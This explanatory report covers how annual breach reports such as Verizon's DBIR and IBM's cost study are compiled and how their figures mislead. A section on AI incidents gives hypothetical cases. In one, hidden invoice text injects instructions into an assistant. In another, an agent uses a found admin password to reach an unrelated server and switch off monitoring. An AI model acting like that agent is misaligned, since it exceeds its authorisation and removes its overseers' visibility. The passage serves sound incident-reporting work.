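# Annual reporting of AI security incidents across industries, and why the data are hard to collect

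## What are annual breach reports, and what would one about AI cover?

An annual breach report collects security incidents from many organisations and describes how the attackers got in, whom they hit and what the damage cost. The widely read ones cover many industries together, including hospitals, banks, mines and government offices. A single company rarely suffers enough incidents to judge its risk from its own records, so security teams, boards, insurers and regulators rely on data from other organisations. No comparably established report yet exists for artificial intelligence (AI), although AI systems are now involved in security incidents as targets and as attackers' tools, and sometimes act outside their limits with no attacker involved.

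### Who makes the reports

The best-known report, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), or DBIR, pools cases that other organisations have already investigated. It is the 19th in its series and covers more than 31,000 incidents from the twelve months to October 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied cases, including incident-response firms, forensic investigators, police forces, law firms, insurance brokers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). Having so many different contributors gives some protection against the bias of any one of them. Verizon adds its own investigations, and its staff translate every case into a shared vocabulary called VERIS so that records from different sources can be combined. Verizon sells network and security services to businesses, and the DBIR advertises its expertise.

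IBM bases its yearly figures on interviews with organisations that have suffered breaches. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announced the latest edition of its Cost of a Data Breach Report, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security leaders and senior executives, according to Claims Journal (2026). Interviewers can ask about things that an investigator's file often lacks, especially costs. The average breach in the study cost $4.99 million. IBM pays for the research, analyses it and publishes it, and also sells security software and AI. It therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that companies using AI in their security operations cut the cost of a breach by almost $2 million, though the finding may be right.

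Mandiant, an incident-response business inside Google Cloud, reports on the break-ins that its own staff investigated. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the year's investigations took more than 500,000 hours. Investigators working inside victims' networks can measure details that survey respondents could only guess at, such as how long an intruder went undetected (a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11). However, the organisations that call in Mandiant are unlikely to be typical. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, also gives recommendations for defenders and describes how the firm's own testers can help.

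Finally, insurers count the claims their customers make. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) draws on data from more than 100,000 policyholders in 2025, and Coalition promotes it with the finding that the average claim cost 19% less than the year before. Coalition has a commercial interest in that result, because it sells itself on helping customers avoid losses. By contrast, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Chubb's average claim from American businesses with revenue of $1 billion or more nearly doubled, from roughly $2.2 million in 2024 to about $4.4 million in 2025, while claims from small and medium-sized firms held steady.

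Both insurers can be right, since each has records only of its own customers. Pooling claims from several insurers partly solves this problem. NetDiligence (2025), a company that sells cyber-risk services, analysed 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. Its sponsors that year included the credit bureau Experian and a law firm, which also sell services to companies that have had a breach or fear one.

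### Events, incidents and breaches

Everyone who makes these reports has to decide what to count, and the everyday terms are less precise than the technical ones. An event is the widest category. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. The guide comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. A large company's systems log enormous numbers of events every day, nearly all harmless.

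An incident is a security event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, meaning that somebody reads or changes something they should not, or stops rightful users from accessing it. This is essentially Verizon's definition. Nelson and colleagues use a wider one from US law, which also includes imminent threats and violations of security policy.

A breach is an incident in which data are confirmed, not just suspected, to have reached an unauthorised person. If criminals flood an online shop with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers and customers cannot load the site for an afternoon, the loss of availability is an incident. It is not a breach because nobody read or copied any data, but it would be one if the criminals had copied the customer list.

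Counting breaches instead of incidents can reverse an industry ranking. The 2026 DBIR lists 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance and 1,492 in healthcare, but healthcare had more breaches, 1,438 to 1,300. Verizon cautions that differences between industries may also reflect reporting rules, outside scrutiny and sample size, so neither ranking shows which sector is at greater risk.

### Counts, exposure and rates

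Telling whether a risk has gone up or down requires a rate of incidents, not just a count. The rate is the count divided by the exposure, meaning the number of systems, users, runs or hours in which an incident could have occurred.

A hypothetical group of companies uses AI assistants to handle customer emails. In the first year, they run 1,000 assistants and record 10 incidents. In the second, they run 4,000 and record 20, but many of the new assistants sit idle and the number of emails handled stays the same.

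| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Assistants in use | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Emails handled | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents per 100 assistants | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per 10,000 emails | 1 | 2 |

The count has doubled, the risk from each assistant has halved, and the risk from each email has doubled. The first row alone isn't enough to work out either risk. The last two rows show opposite trends because they measure different risks. A manager deciding whether to install one more assistant may want the rate per assistant, while one deciding whether to send more email through the existing assistants needs the rate per email.

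Counts can also rise because a report's publisher collected more data. The previous DBIR covered 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The 2026 edition has more than 22,000 breaches, an increase of about 80%. Verizon explains that it recruited more contributors and collected more material in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware gangs' activity. It also warns that contributors come and go from year to year. Breaches may well have become more frequent, but the growth in the total is poor evidence of that.

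Percentages in these publications often look like rates but don't measure how often breaches happen. Verizon reports that ransomware (malicious software used for extortion, typically by locking up the victim's files) featured in 48% of the breaches in its collection. That share would be the same if every kind of breach became half as common. IBM's figures can't show how likely a breach is either, because all 602 organisations in its survey had suffered one.

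Insurers are better placed to calculate a claims rate because they know how many policies they have sold as well as how many claims they have received. Coalition's customers made claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026).

The rate still needs careful interpretation, because it can rise when an insurer covers a larger share of big businesses, even if no customer's risk changes. It was 1.21% for businesses with revenue below $25 million and 5.72% for those above $100 million. If an insurer had only these two kinds of customer, and the larger businesses went from 5% to 10% of its policies, its overall rate would rise from about 1.44% to about 1.66%.

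### AI as target, tool and source

A report about AI would need the same components as other annual breach reports, and would also have to distinguish the role AI played in each incident. An AI security incident is a security event in which an AI system is the target, the attacker's tool, or the source of the unauthorised action. These roles call for different defences, and different parties hold the evidence about them.

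AI is the *target* when someone attacks the AI system itself. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming invoices. A fraudster sends one containing white-on-white text that tells the assistant to forward the supplier list to an outside address, and the assistant does so. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, lists it among attacks on AI, along with stealing a model and tampering with training data.

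AI is the *tool* when an attacker uses it against something else. For example, a thief might clone a finance director's voice from a conference recording, then telephone the payroll clerk and ask for an urgent transfer. The company that loses the money may not own any AI system. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, says AI can play this role as a deceiver, as in a more convincing phishing message, or as a force-multiplier, as when it carries out an attack campaign by itself. Nelson notes that defenders also use AI in both ways.

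AI is the *source* when the AI system takes an unauthorised action that no attacker induced. For example, a programmer asks an AI agent (a system that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text) to speed up a slow test. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old log file, uses it to log in to a server outside its task, and switches off a monitoring program that was slowing the test down, none of which anyone asked it to do. This report calls such events control incidents, after a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA). The three agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier federal documents used "AI". Their definition of an "SI control incident" requires that an agent take significant uninstructed actions that compromise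 the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the organisation is harmed.

An AI system is the source of an incident, rather than the target, when its action is uninstructed. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction. The invoice assistant therefore belongs in a different category from the programmer's agent, even though both broke their owners' rules. A control incident does not have to be a cyberattack. The agencies also mention unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the movement of physical machinery. One event can fit two descriptions, as when an agent breaks out of its task and compromises another company's system on the way.

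Raunak and Cihon's workshop slides instead divide the field in two. They put criminal misuse of a model and a model's own malfunction under one heading, harms that AI induces. That is workable for organising a government response, but for data collection it combines cases that different people would have to report. A payroll clerk deceived by a voice can report the theft but often cannot tell whether the voice was synthetic. The company whose model produced the voice may have a record of the request but not know that a theft followed. In a control incident, the organisation running the agent may be the only one that knows anything happened.

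### What the existing reports record about AI

Current breach reports mostly cover AI as a tool for attackers, along with employees' own use of it. Verizon's AI findings for 2026 concern attackers who sought a model's help and staff who send company material to AI services without their employer's approval, known as shadow AI. IBM's claim that one in four malicious breaches was AI-enabled refers mostly to deepfake impersonation and malware. Kutscher describes malicious programs that query a language model while they run, but does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The data behind these findings end in February 2026 or earlier, which is a long time ago in this field.

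The main exception concerns attacks on AI itself. More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's survey reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, most often through the software around the model: compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces, or badly configured cloud services.

None of the headline figures in these reports counts AI as a source. Such a count would be awkward under the VERIS vocabulary, which sorts the actors behind an incident into outsiders, insiders and business partners. An AI agent acting on nobody's instructions doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

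People who buy, insure or supervise AI systems want the sort of evidence they already have about ransomware. They want to know how often attackers subvert a company's AI assistant and how often agents exceed their limits, relative to how much these systems are used. Developers hold some of the records needed to work this out and the companies that deploy AI hold others, but neither has much reason to share them with a rival or a researcher.

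NIST, NSA and CISA list notifying the government and sharing information publicly among ten voluntary key practices. California and the European Union require some developers to report certain serious events to an authority, but this falls short of giving case records to a body that pools them. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May 2026 workshop, similarly distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formally notifying an authority of a single incident.

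NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, reports the findings of a workshop that more than 400 people attended. It lists two tasks still to be done: sharing incident information, and settling who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users. Verizon can publish its Data Breach Investigations Report because almost a hundred organisations send it their cases every year. Nobody yet receives AI incidents from a comparable range of contributors, or knows how many AI systems were running when the incidents took place.

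## How is an annual breach report made?

Verizon builds its figures from case files and IBM from interviews, so the two reports are open to different errors. Both companies candidly describe the weaknesses of their methods, but at the back of the report, where readers looking for a headline figure may never see them.

### From case file to database

The 2026 DBIR covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Verizon's staff spent the following months collecting, anonymising and analysing the records. The company announced the results on 19 May 2026 in the press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*. By then the oldest incidents were more than 18 months old.

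Verizon's investigators enter their client cases into the database through a web form built on VERIS. Some contributors also record their cases in VERIS, while others use their own formats, which Verizon converts. Verizon says that most of this sharing is now automated and that most contributors no longer code their incidents by hand. Verizon also adds incidents to the database that have become public.

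Contributors leave out anything that could identify a victim, so Verizon can't match a famous breach to its own record of it. Many contributors would probably send nothing if they had to identify victims. Anonymity presumably also makes it harder to notice when two contributors, such as an insurer and a forensic firm, report the same breach.

Software then fills each record's empty fields with "unknown", checks that the entries are consistent, and adds any entries that follow from others. For example, if a hacker came in through a web application, Verizon's tools add a web application to the list of affected assets. Analysts study the results, ask contributors about them, clean the data and run the analysis again. The process repeats every night for about two months.

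Each record must also pass a quality test. VERIS offers a fixed list of values for most fields, and a record normally needs at least seven such values across 34 fields, including at least one known type of action, such as hacking. Verizon waives the minimum of seven for attacks that flood a site with traffic, and makes exceptions for confirmed breaches. Verizon also leaves out cases that harmed only private individuals, such as someone whose home laptop was infected with ransomware from a game cheat. The roughly 31,000 incidents that passed involved organisations in 145 countries.

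According to an appendix to Verizon's report by Tony Martin-Vegue, a cyber-risk specialist, an attack appears in the report only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, the record passes the quality test, and a contributor has access to it. The data therefore omit blocked attacks and thefts that nobody notices.

### Describing an incident in VERIS

Verizon first used the VERIS vocabulary only to produce the DBIR. It later documented VERIS so that other organisations could share incident data too, according to Verizon's *VERIS Framework Enables the Sharing of Security Incident Data Across the Globe*. According to the VERIS guide from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, each record answers four questions: whose actions affected the asset (the *actor*), what the actions were (the *action*), which things they affected (the *asset*), and how they affected them (the *attribute*).

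Assets include servers, laptops and printed documents. They also include people, because a criminal can deceive an employee as well as break into a machine. The attributes are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Actions fall into seven categories, which the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024) defines for that state's agencies.

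| Action | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | Malicious software running without the owner's informed consent | A program that records passwords |
| Hacking | Getting into or harming systems without authorisation | Logging in with a stolen password |
| Social | Deceiving, manipulating or intimidating people | A phishing email |
| Misuse | Insiders or partners abusing access they legitimately have | A billing clerk looking up customers' details to sell |
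| Physical | Theft, tampering or force by someone on the spot | Stealing a laptop from a car |
| Error | Mistakes and omissions | Emailing a file to the wrong customer |
| Environmental | Natural events and hazards around the equipment | A leaking pipe that floods a server room |

Malware and hacking often occur together. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes malware as automated activity and hacking as the work of someone at a keyboard.

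Consider an ordinary case. An accounts clerk at a company that distributes dental supplies opens an email that looks like an overdue invoice. The attachment installs a program that records the clerk's password. That night a criminal gang uses the password to log in to the file server, copies the customer records, and runs ransomware that encrypts the originals. In the morning the staff find a ransom note. An analyst might code the case like this:

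| Field | Entry | Fact behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Status and date | Confirmed incident, March 2025 | The company verified the attack |
| Victim | Industry, country and number of employees | The record leaves out the company's name |
| Discovery | From outside, by the attacker's own message | The ransom note |
| Actor | External; organised crime; financial motive | The gang wanted money |
| Action: social | Phishing, by email | The fake invoice |
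| Action: malware | Password capture, by email attachment; ransomware, installed by the attacker | The two malicious programs |
| Action: hacking | Use of stolen credentials | The night-time login |
| Asset | Person; user device; server | The clerk, the clerk's laptop and the file server |
| Attribute: confidentiality | Data disclosed | The gang copied customer records |
| Attribute: integrity | Software installed; a person's behaviour altered | The malware, and the clerk's decision to open the file |
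| Attribute: availability | Data made inaccessible | The encrypted files |
| Impact | Cost of recovery, if known | Bills from specialists |

The case counts as one breach because the company confirmed the copying. It also adds one each to the social, malware and hacking counts, so the DBIR's percentages can add up to far more than 100%. In Verizon's example, attackers used phishing, password-recording software and stolen credentials in each of five breaches, so the three kinds of action add up to 300%.

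Incident records vary in detail. The simplest valid record in the VERIS starter guide confirms that an incident happened in 2017 and lists the actor, action, asset and attribute as "unknown". Verizon's quality test would exclude it. If a record passes the test with some fields unknown, Verizon leaves it out of the calculations that need those fields, so charts in the same report have different denominators.

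Coding also takes judgement. In the worked example in VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance*, an employee loses an encrypted, password-protected laptop. The guidance treats this as an error that affects confidentiality, because the company no longer has possession of the device, but marks data disclosure as "no". The loss is therefore recorded as an incident, though a coder who assumed that somebody had read the files would record it as a breach.

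The order of events is harder to record. Version 1.3.2 of VERIS has no field for it, and Verizon describes sequencing as the main addition it is considering for version 2.0. Yet one of the DBIR's best-known charts ranks the ways attackers first get in, using the earliest step that Verizon can determine. The chart would count the dental supplier's breach as phishing, although the gang also needed the stolen password to reach the server.

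### What the margin of error leaves out

That chart shows how a method can change a trend. In the previous edition, credential abuse (getting in with stolen or guessed passwords) was the most common first step, at 22% of breaches, excluding those caused by errors or by insiders' misuse. In the 2026 edition it fell to 13%, but that drop doesn't by itself show that criminals were rapidly losing interest in passwords.

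However, Verizon had added pretexting to the list of first steps. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to respond, whereas pretexting involves a live exchange under a false story, as when a caller pretends to be a locked-out employee and persuades the help desk to reset a password. Pretexting and credential abuse often occur in the same breach, so some cases that Verizon would once have listed under credential abuse now appear under pretexting. Without the new category, the figure for credential abuse would have been 16%, so a third of the nine-point fall came from the change in categories. When methods are counted at any stage of a breach, not just the first, credential abuse has the highest figure, at 39%.

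The remaining six points could reflect real changes in criminals' habits or in Verizon's sources. Verizon now collects big extortion campaigns in bulk. If one of them used the same software flaw against hundreds of companies, adding all its victims would raise the share of breaches that began with a flaw and lower the shares that began in other ways. The published percentages don't separate the two explanations.

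Verizon puts the margin of error at no more than 0.7 percentage points for its incidents as a whole and 0.9 for its breaches, with wider margins for smaller groups. Many bars in its charts have slanted ends, which mark the range of values consistent with the data at a 95% confidence level. If the slanted parts of two bars overlap, readers shouldn't treat one as larger than the other. Verizon gives no counts or percentages for groups of fewer than 30 cases and doesn't analyse groups of fewer than five.

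A 95% confidence interval reflects the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. If researchers took many random samples from the same population of breaches and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* breaches, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This formula doesn't account for where the breaches came from.

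Suppose that every year forensic firms find ransomware in 60% of the breaches they handle and police forces find it in 20% of theirs. In the first year, each group submits 5,000 breaches, and the combined share is 40%, give or take 1 point. In the second year, the forensic firms submit 15,000 and the police again submit 5,000, so the combined share is 50%, give or take 0.7 points. The intervals don't overlap, so the rise looks real, but it comes entirely from the forensic firms' larger share of the cases. Collecting more cases in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 50%. Comparing only contributors that supplied similar numbers of cases in both years would help more.

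Verizon calls its data a sample of convenience, meaning the cases it could get, and does not claim that they represent all breaches. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the data, and classified ones are less likely to. Ransomware may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. Verizon also acknowledges confirmation bias, because its analysts search the whole dataset for patterns and have no separate data to test them on. They describe the work as exploratory and say it can establish correlations but not causes.

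Verizon defends its figures on the grounds that it has many kinds of contributor and reviews the data consistently. This defence is reasonable for large differences within one edition. If 48% of the breaches involved ransomware and only a few per cent involved something else, no plausible mix of contributors would reverse the order. A difference of a few percentage points between one year and the next is much weaker evidence of a real change.

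The DBIR takes some of its figures from scans for unpatched software, simulated phishing campaigns and records of what employees upload, rather than from incidents. The upload records include its data on shadow AI. These datasets can be huge, but they usually come from fewer sources than the incident data. The data on how quickly companies patch known flaws contain more than a billion records, while the chart of how often people fall for simulated attacks by phone or text message covers 35 campaigns. These figures appear in the same report as the 22,000 breaches, so the sample size printed beneath each chart is worth checking.

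### How IBM and Ponemon price a breach

Ponemon's researchers interview people at the breached company to estimate how many customers left afterwards. A forensic investigator can usually say how the attacker got in, but rarely knows how many customers the company lost. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* describes the method in detail, and the 2026 edition follows the same broad design.

Ponemon recruits a different group of breached organisations for each edition and tries to match it to earlier groups by industry, number of staff, location and size of breach. The 600 organisations in the 2025 study came from 16 countries or regions and 17 industries. Researchers held 3,470 interviews, almost six per organisation, with people who knew about the breach and its costs, including IT staff, chief executives and heads of finance.

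For each type of cost, interviewees mark a value on a number line instead of giving an exact figure. IBM says this protects confidentiality and persuades more people to answer. Interviewees estimate indirect costs and lost opportunities separately, and the researchers check the answers for consistency. The researchers do not collect information that identifies the organisation, so nobody outside the study can compare the answers with a company's accounts.

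The researchers then add up the cost of four groups of activities, a technique called activity-based costing:

- *Detection and escalation*: forensic investigators, audits, crisis management and briefings for the board.
- *Notification*: letters, calls and emails to the people affected, and dealings with regulators.
- *Response after the breach*: help desks, credit monitoring, legal fees, fines, and discounts for unhappy customers.
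- *Lost business*: revenue lost while systems are down, customers who leave, new customers who never arrive, and damage to reputation.

Many items in the first three groups produce an invoice or a payslip, but lost business doesn't, so someone has to estimate how many customers left because of the breach, rather than because of a price rise or a better offer elsewhere, and what they would have spent. Two careful people at the same company could give quite different estimates.

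IBM also defines a breach more broadly than Verizon does. Its definition includes events that *potentially* put confidential records at risk, so a misconfigured database that nobody is known to have opened could be a breach in IBM's study but not in Verizon's. Multiplying IBM's average cost by Verizon's number of breaches would therefore be a mistake.

IBM leaves out very small and very large breaches when it calculates the average cost of a breach. The 2025 study covered breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and the limits in 2026 were almost the same. The $4.99 million average therefore doesn't cover the thefts of millions of records that make the news.

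Ponemon used a non-statistical sample, choosing organisations by judgement instead of at random, so IBM says margins of error and confidence intervals can't apply. It didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. IBM thinks the selection favoured organisations with more mature security or privacy programmes. This could push the average either way, because such organisations may contain breaches faster but may also track their spending better. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) finds the same limitations in the latest edition.

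The yearly trend is difficult to interpret because each edition studies different organisations. The global average fell by 9% in the 2025 edition and rose by 12% in the 2026 edition. Ponemon matches the organisations by industry and size, which removes some of the differences between the groups, but not those it didn't match or couldn't observe. The 12% rise may well be real, but the study can't show how large a change could arise from the choice of organisations alone.

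Figures for individual countries and industries are based on far fewer answers. The 2026 average for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg comes from 34 organisations, according to IBM. Healthcare made up 2% of the 2025 sample, or about a dozen organisations. Its average breach cost was $7.42 million that year and $6.64 million in 2026. One or two unusually expensive breaches in the 2025 sample could account for the whole difference.

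### Heavy tails and unstable averages

Breach losses tend to have a heavy tail, meaning that most are modest but a few enormous ones make up much of the total. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined a decade of publicly recorded breaches, measuring size by the number of records exposed, and found that neither size nor frequency had increased, despite alarming reports of growth. The sizes fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. With such a distribution, a breach larger than any before it will occur from time to time even when the underlying risk stays the same.

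In a log-normal distribution, the mean is larger than the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ is 2, the mean breach is more than seven times the size of the median breach. Edwards and colleagues' result is about records, so it doesn't prove that costs follow the same distribution, but costs do vary widely. In Ponemon's *First Annual Cost of Cyber Crime Study*, from 2010, annual losses at 45 companies ranged from $1 million to $52 million, with a median of $3.8 million. The largest loss alone added nearly $1.2 million to the group's mean.

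One very large breach can raise the mean cost without changing the median. If nine companies have breaches that cost 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 million dollars, the mean and median are both $3 million. If the last company loses $96 million instead of $6 million, the mean rises to $13 million, more than eight of the nine companies lost, while the median stays at $3 million. A security manager who wants to know what an ordinary breach costs would do better with the median. An insurer that has to pay all nine claims needs $117 million, and would be $90 million short if it planned on nine times the median.

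Surveys add a further problem, because a single false answer can greatly inflate the total. Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, found in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that one or two answers could supply most of a survey's total. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who falsely reports a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Exaggerated losses don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

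IBM's study is less prone to this problem than a survey of the public. Every organisation in it has had a breach, so the result doesn't depend on the few respondents with something to report, and IBM does not scale the average up to a national total. IBM also argues that the study is benchmark research rather than an ordinary survey because it examines organisations, not individuals. The researchers conduct several interviews per organisation, which gives them a chance to catch one person's mistake. The limits on breach size exclude many of the most extreme cases, although a breach of modest size can still be extremely expensive. Ponemon Institute (2011) defended an earlier American edition by saying that its figures were cost estimates from real incidents, not answers to hypothetical questions. That answers the objection that the costs are imaginary, but it doesn't settle whether the estimates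 are accurate. IBM itself warns that respondents may not have answered truthfully and that extrapolating costs may introduce bias. Publishing the median and the spread next to the mean would answer part of the objection with little effort.

The cost per record is the figure most open to misuse. In the 2026 study, each customer record cost $192 on average, according to Emerging Europe. Multiplying that by the number of customers in a database can give a misleading total, because many costs barely depend on the number of records. For example, a company might pay $1 million for investigators and lawyers regardless of the size of the breach, plus $5 for each person it has to contact. A breach of 5,000 records would then cost $205 per record, while a breach of 10 million would cost $5.10 per record, or $51 million in total. Applying the $205 figure to the larger breach would predict a loss of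 just over $2 billion, about 40 times too much. IBM advises against using its per-record average for breaches involving millions of records.

Verizon once built its own cost model, and its estimates per record were far below Ponemon's average at the time of $201. Part of the gap came from what each counted. TechBeacon's *Data breach cost estimates get it wrong* says "soft" costs made up 40% of Ponemon's figure. Removing them leaves about $121, which is closer to the top of Verizon's range.

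The number of records in a breach gives some indication of the loss. ISACA's *The True Cost of a Data Breach* describes a statistical model, based on 265 incidents, for predicting the loss from the number of records, the company's revenue, its history of breaches, its sector, whether the breach was malicious and whether anyone sued. Only the number of records made a significant difference. Even with all of these facts about each incident, the model explained less than half (46%) of the variation in losses, measured on a logarithmic scale.

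## How do boards and regulators use breach reports?

Figures from breach reports often reach boards and regulators second-hand, through a security manager's budget request, a law firm's briefing or a footnote in a proposed rule. These sources tend to omit sample sizes and other qualifications. It is much easier to find people citing the reports than decisions the reports changed.

### How the figures reach directors

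IBM markets its *Cost of a Data Breach Report* to security leaders as a source of "quantifiable evidence" (2023 edition). SecureWorld's trade-press article *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* describes the latest edition as the one security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". If that is right, many managers already know what they want to buy when they open the report, and need a number that will win approval. For security AI, SecureWorld suggests comparing the saving IBM reports, nearly $2 million per breach, with the price of the tools and staff.

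Directors can also compare their company with its peers. Organisations in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. Those that took fewer than 200 days had average costs of $4.32 million, against $5.65 million for the rest. SecureWorld attributes the gap almost entirely to speed, but the study compares different breaches at different companies, and a complicated break-in is likely both to take longer to clear up and to cost more. So a company that cut its response time from 210 days to 190 couldn't count on saving the $1.33 million difference.

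Law firms turn the findings into lists of priorities. Mintz's briefing for executives, *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, starts with the finding that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. Its six questions for management follow from that finding and include how quickly the company installs critical updates and whether it knows which of its systems can be reached from the internet.

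The questions are sensible, but Mintz slightly changes Verizon's finding. Mintz writes that attackers exploited *known* flaws, while Verizon's 31% figure covers vulnerabilities in general. The difference matters because no update can stop an attack on a flaw that the software's maker hasn't yet fixed. The ranking also covers only the attacker's first step, and password abuse is still the most common method across a whole breach. A board that saw only the ranking might move money away from protecting passwords. Mintz guards against this by keeping multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on its list of priorities.

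There is less evidence about what directors do with such briefings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, collected some for a rule on cyber disclosure. The SEC (2023) cites a survey in which audit committee members named cybersecurity as a top area of focus. It also cites an analysis of America's 100 highest-revenue companies, 95% of which told shareholders in 2022 that their risk oversight included cybersecurity, up from 76% in 2018. Boards discuss the subject, but neither finding shows that a breach report prompted the discussion or changed its outcome.

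IBM's own research gives some reason to doubt that breach reports lead companies to raise security budgets. Only 64% of organisations said that suffering a breach had led them to increase security spending, according to SecureWorld. In a follow-up study, 85% said that awareness of the most capable AI models was pushing them to spend more. Some of the 36% that didn't report an increase after a breach may already have had adequate budgets. But if a company's own breach often fails to raise its budget, an average of other companies' losses probably doesn't often raise it either.

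### From an industry figure to a company's own risk

The appendix by Tony Martin-Vegue in Verizon's 2026 report describes a more careful way to use the data. A company starts with the pattern of breaches among organisations of its industry, size and region, then judges whether its own position is better or worse. The strongest evidence is its record of past incidents, what hired testers find when they try to break in, whether it lacks the defences that failed elsewhere, and how well it detects intruders. Conversations with peers and the questions on insurers' application forms are weaker evidence.

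Martin-Vegue illustrates this with the example of a hospital that reads that healthcare breaches commonly involve phishing followed by password theft. The hospital concludes that it is more vulnerable than the baseline because phishers have fooled its staff twice in eighteen months, 28% of employees click on simulated phishing messages, and its remote-access system has no multifactor authentication. It fixes its remote-access system, trains staff continuously and runs a phishing simulation every month. Six months later, the click rate has fallen to 8%.

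In this illustrative example, the report changes a decision, although most of the persuasive evidence comes from the hospital itself. The hospital uses the industry data to decide where to look first.

Money is harder to transfer from an industry to a company. IBM's average describes what a breach cost organisations that had one. A company deciding how much to spend needs its expected annual loss:

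expected annual loss = chance of a breach in a year × average cost if one happens

A company that budgets IBM's average breach cost of $4.99 million as its expected annual loss is assuming that it will suffer one average breach every year. Suppose a small manufacturer has a 2% chance of a breach each year, at an average cost of $500,000. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year. A vendor offers a system that would halve the chance of a breach for $200,000 a year. If the manufacturer uses IBM's average as its expected loss, the system appears to save about $2.5 million a year, but it would save only $5,000. The same mistake can also lead a company to spend too little. A bank with a 10% annual chance of a $100 million breach has an expected loss of $10 million a year, about twice IBM's figure.

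The $2 million saving from security AI also needs to be multiplied by the yearly chance of a breach. For a company with a 5% chance, the saving is worth $100,000 a year, and only if the AI caused the whole difference in cost.

Managers can also choose among averages. An American hospital could quote $4.99 million for all organisations, $6.64 million for healthcare or $11.5 million for the United States, and a manager who wants a bigger budget has a reason to pick the highest. DeepStrike (2026), a security company's blog, recommends using the healthcare and American figures to help plan budgets and insurance, but warns that such averages don't precisely predict any one firm's loss.

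### The DBIR and the CIS Controls

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes the CIS Critical Security Controls, a numbered list of defensive measures that organisations use as a standard. Verizon links to a table that maps VERIS categories to these Controls, so an analyst can look up the recommended defence against a type of attack.

CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* matches the latest findings to security controls. For the exploitation of software flaws, it lists Control 2, keeping an inventory of software, and Control 7, continuously finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A company needs both, because its IT department won't update a file-transfer program it doesn't know the company has. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon's scanning data show that organisations fully fixed only 26%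 of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

CIS has contributed to the DBIR for 13 years. CIS's *Episode 188*, a podcast with one of the report's authors, covers how CIS contributed to the 2026 edition and how that edition informs the Controls. Verizon recommends CIS's Controls based on findings that CIS helps to produce, and CIS cites that recommendation in support of the Controls. The advice may be good, but the recommendation isn't independent confirmation of it. CIS presents the 2026 findings as reinforcing its existing list and names no Control that it added or rewrote because of them. The clearest effect of the findings is to help organisations that can't do everything at once see which Controls address the most common attacks.

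Matching an attack to a defence doesn't show how well the defence works. CIS reports that 83% of incidents in which intruders gained extra privileges on a system did not involve exploiting a vulnerability. It uses this figure to recommend its Benchmarks, which are guides to configuring software securely. But those incidents also include the abuse of stolen credentials, so 83% isn't the share that better configuration would have prevented. Measuring that share would require breach rates for companies that follow the guides and for similar companies that don't.

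### The SEC's disclosure rule

When the SEC (2022) proposed new cyber disclosure rules, it argued that companies' growing reliance on outside suppliers had increased their risk. In footnotes, it cited IBM's finding that 15% of attacks began through misconfigured cloud services, and a Ponemon survey in which 53% of respondents had suffered a breach through a third party within two years, at an average cost of $7.5 million.

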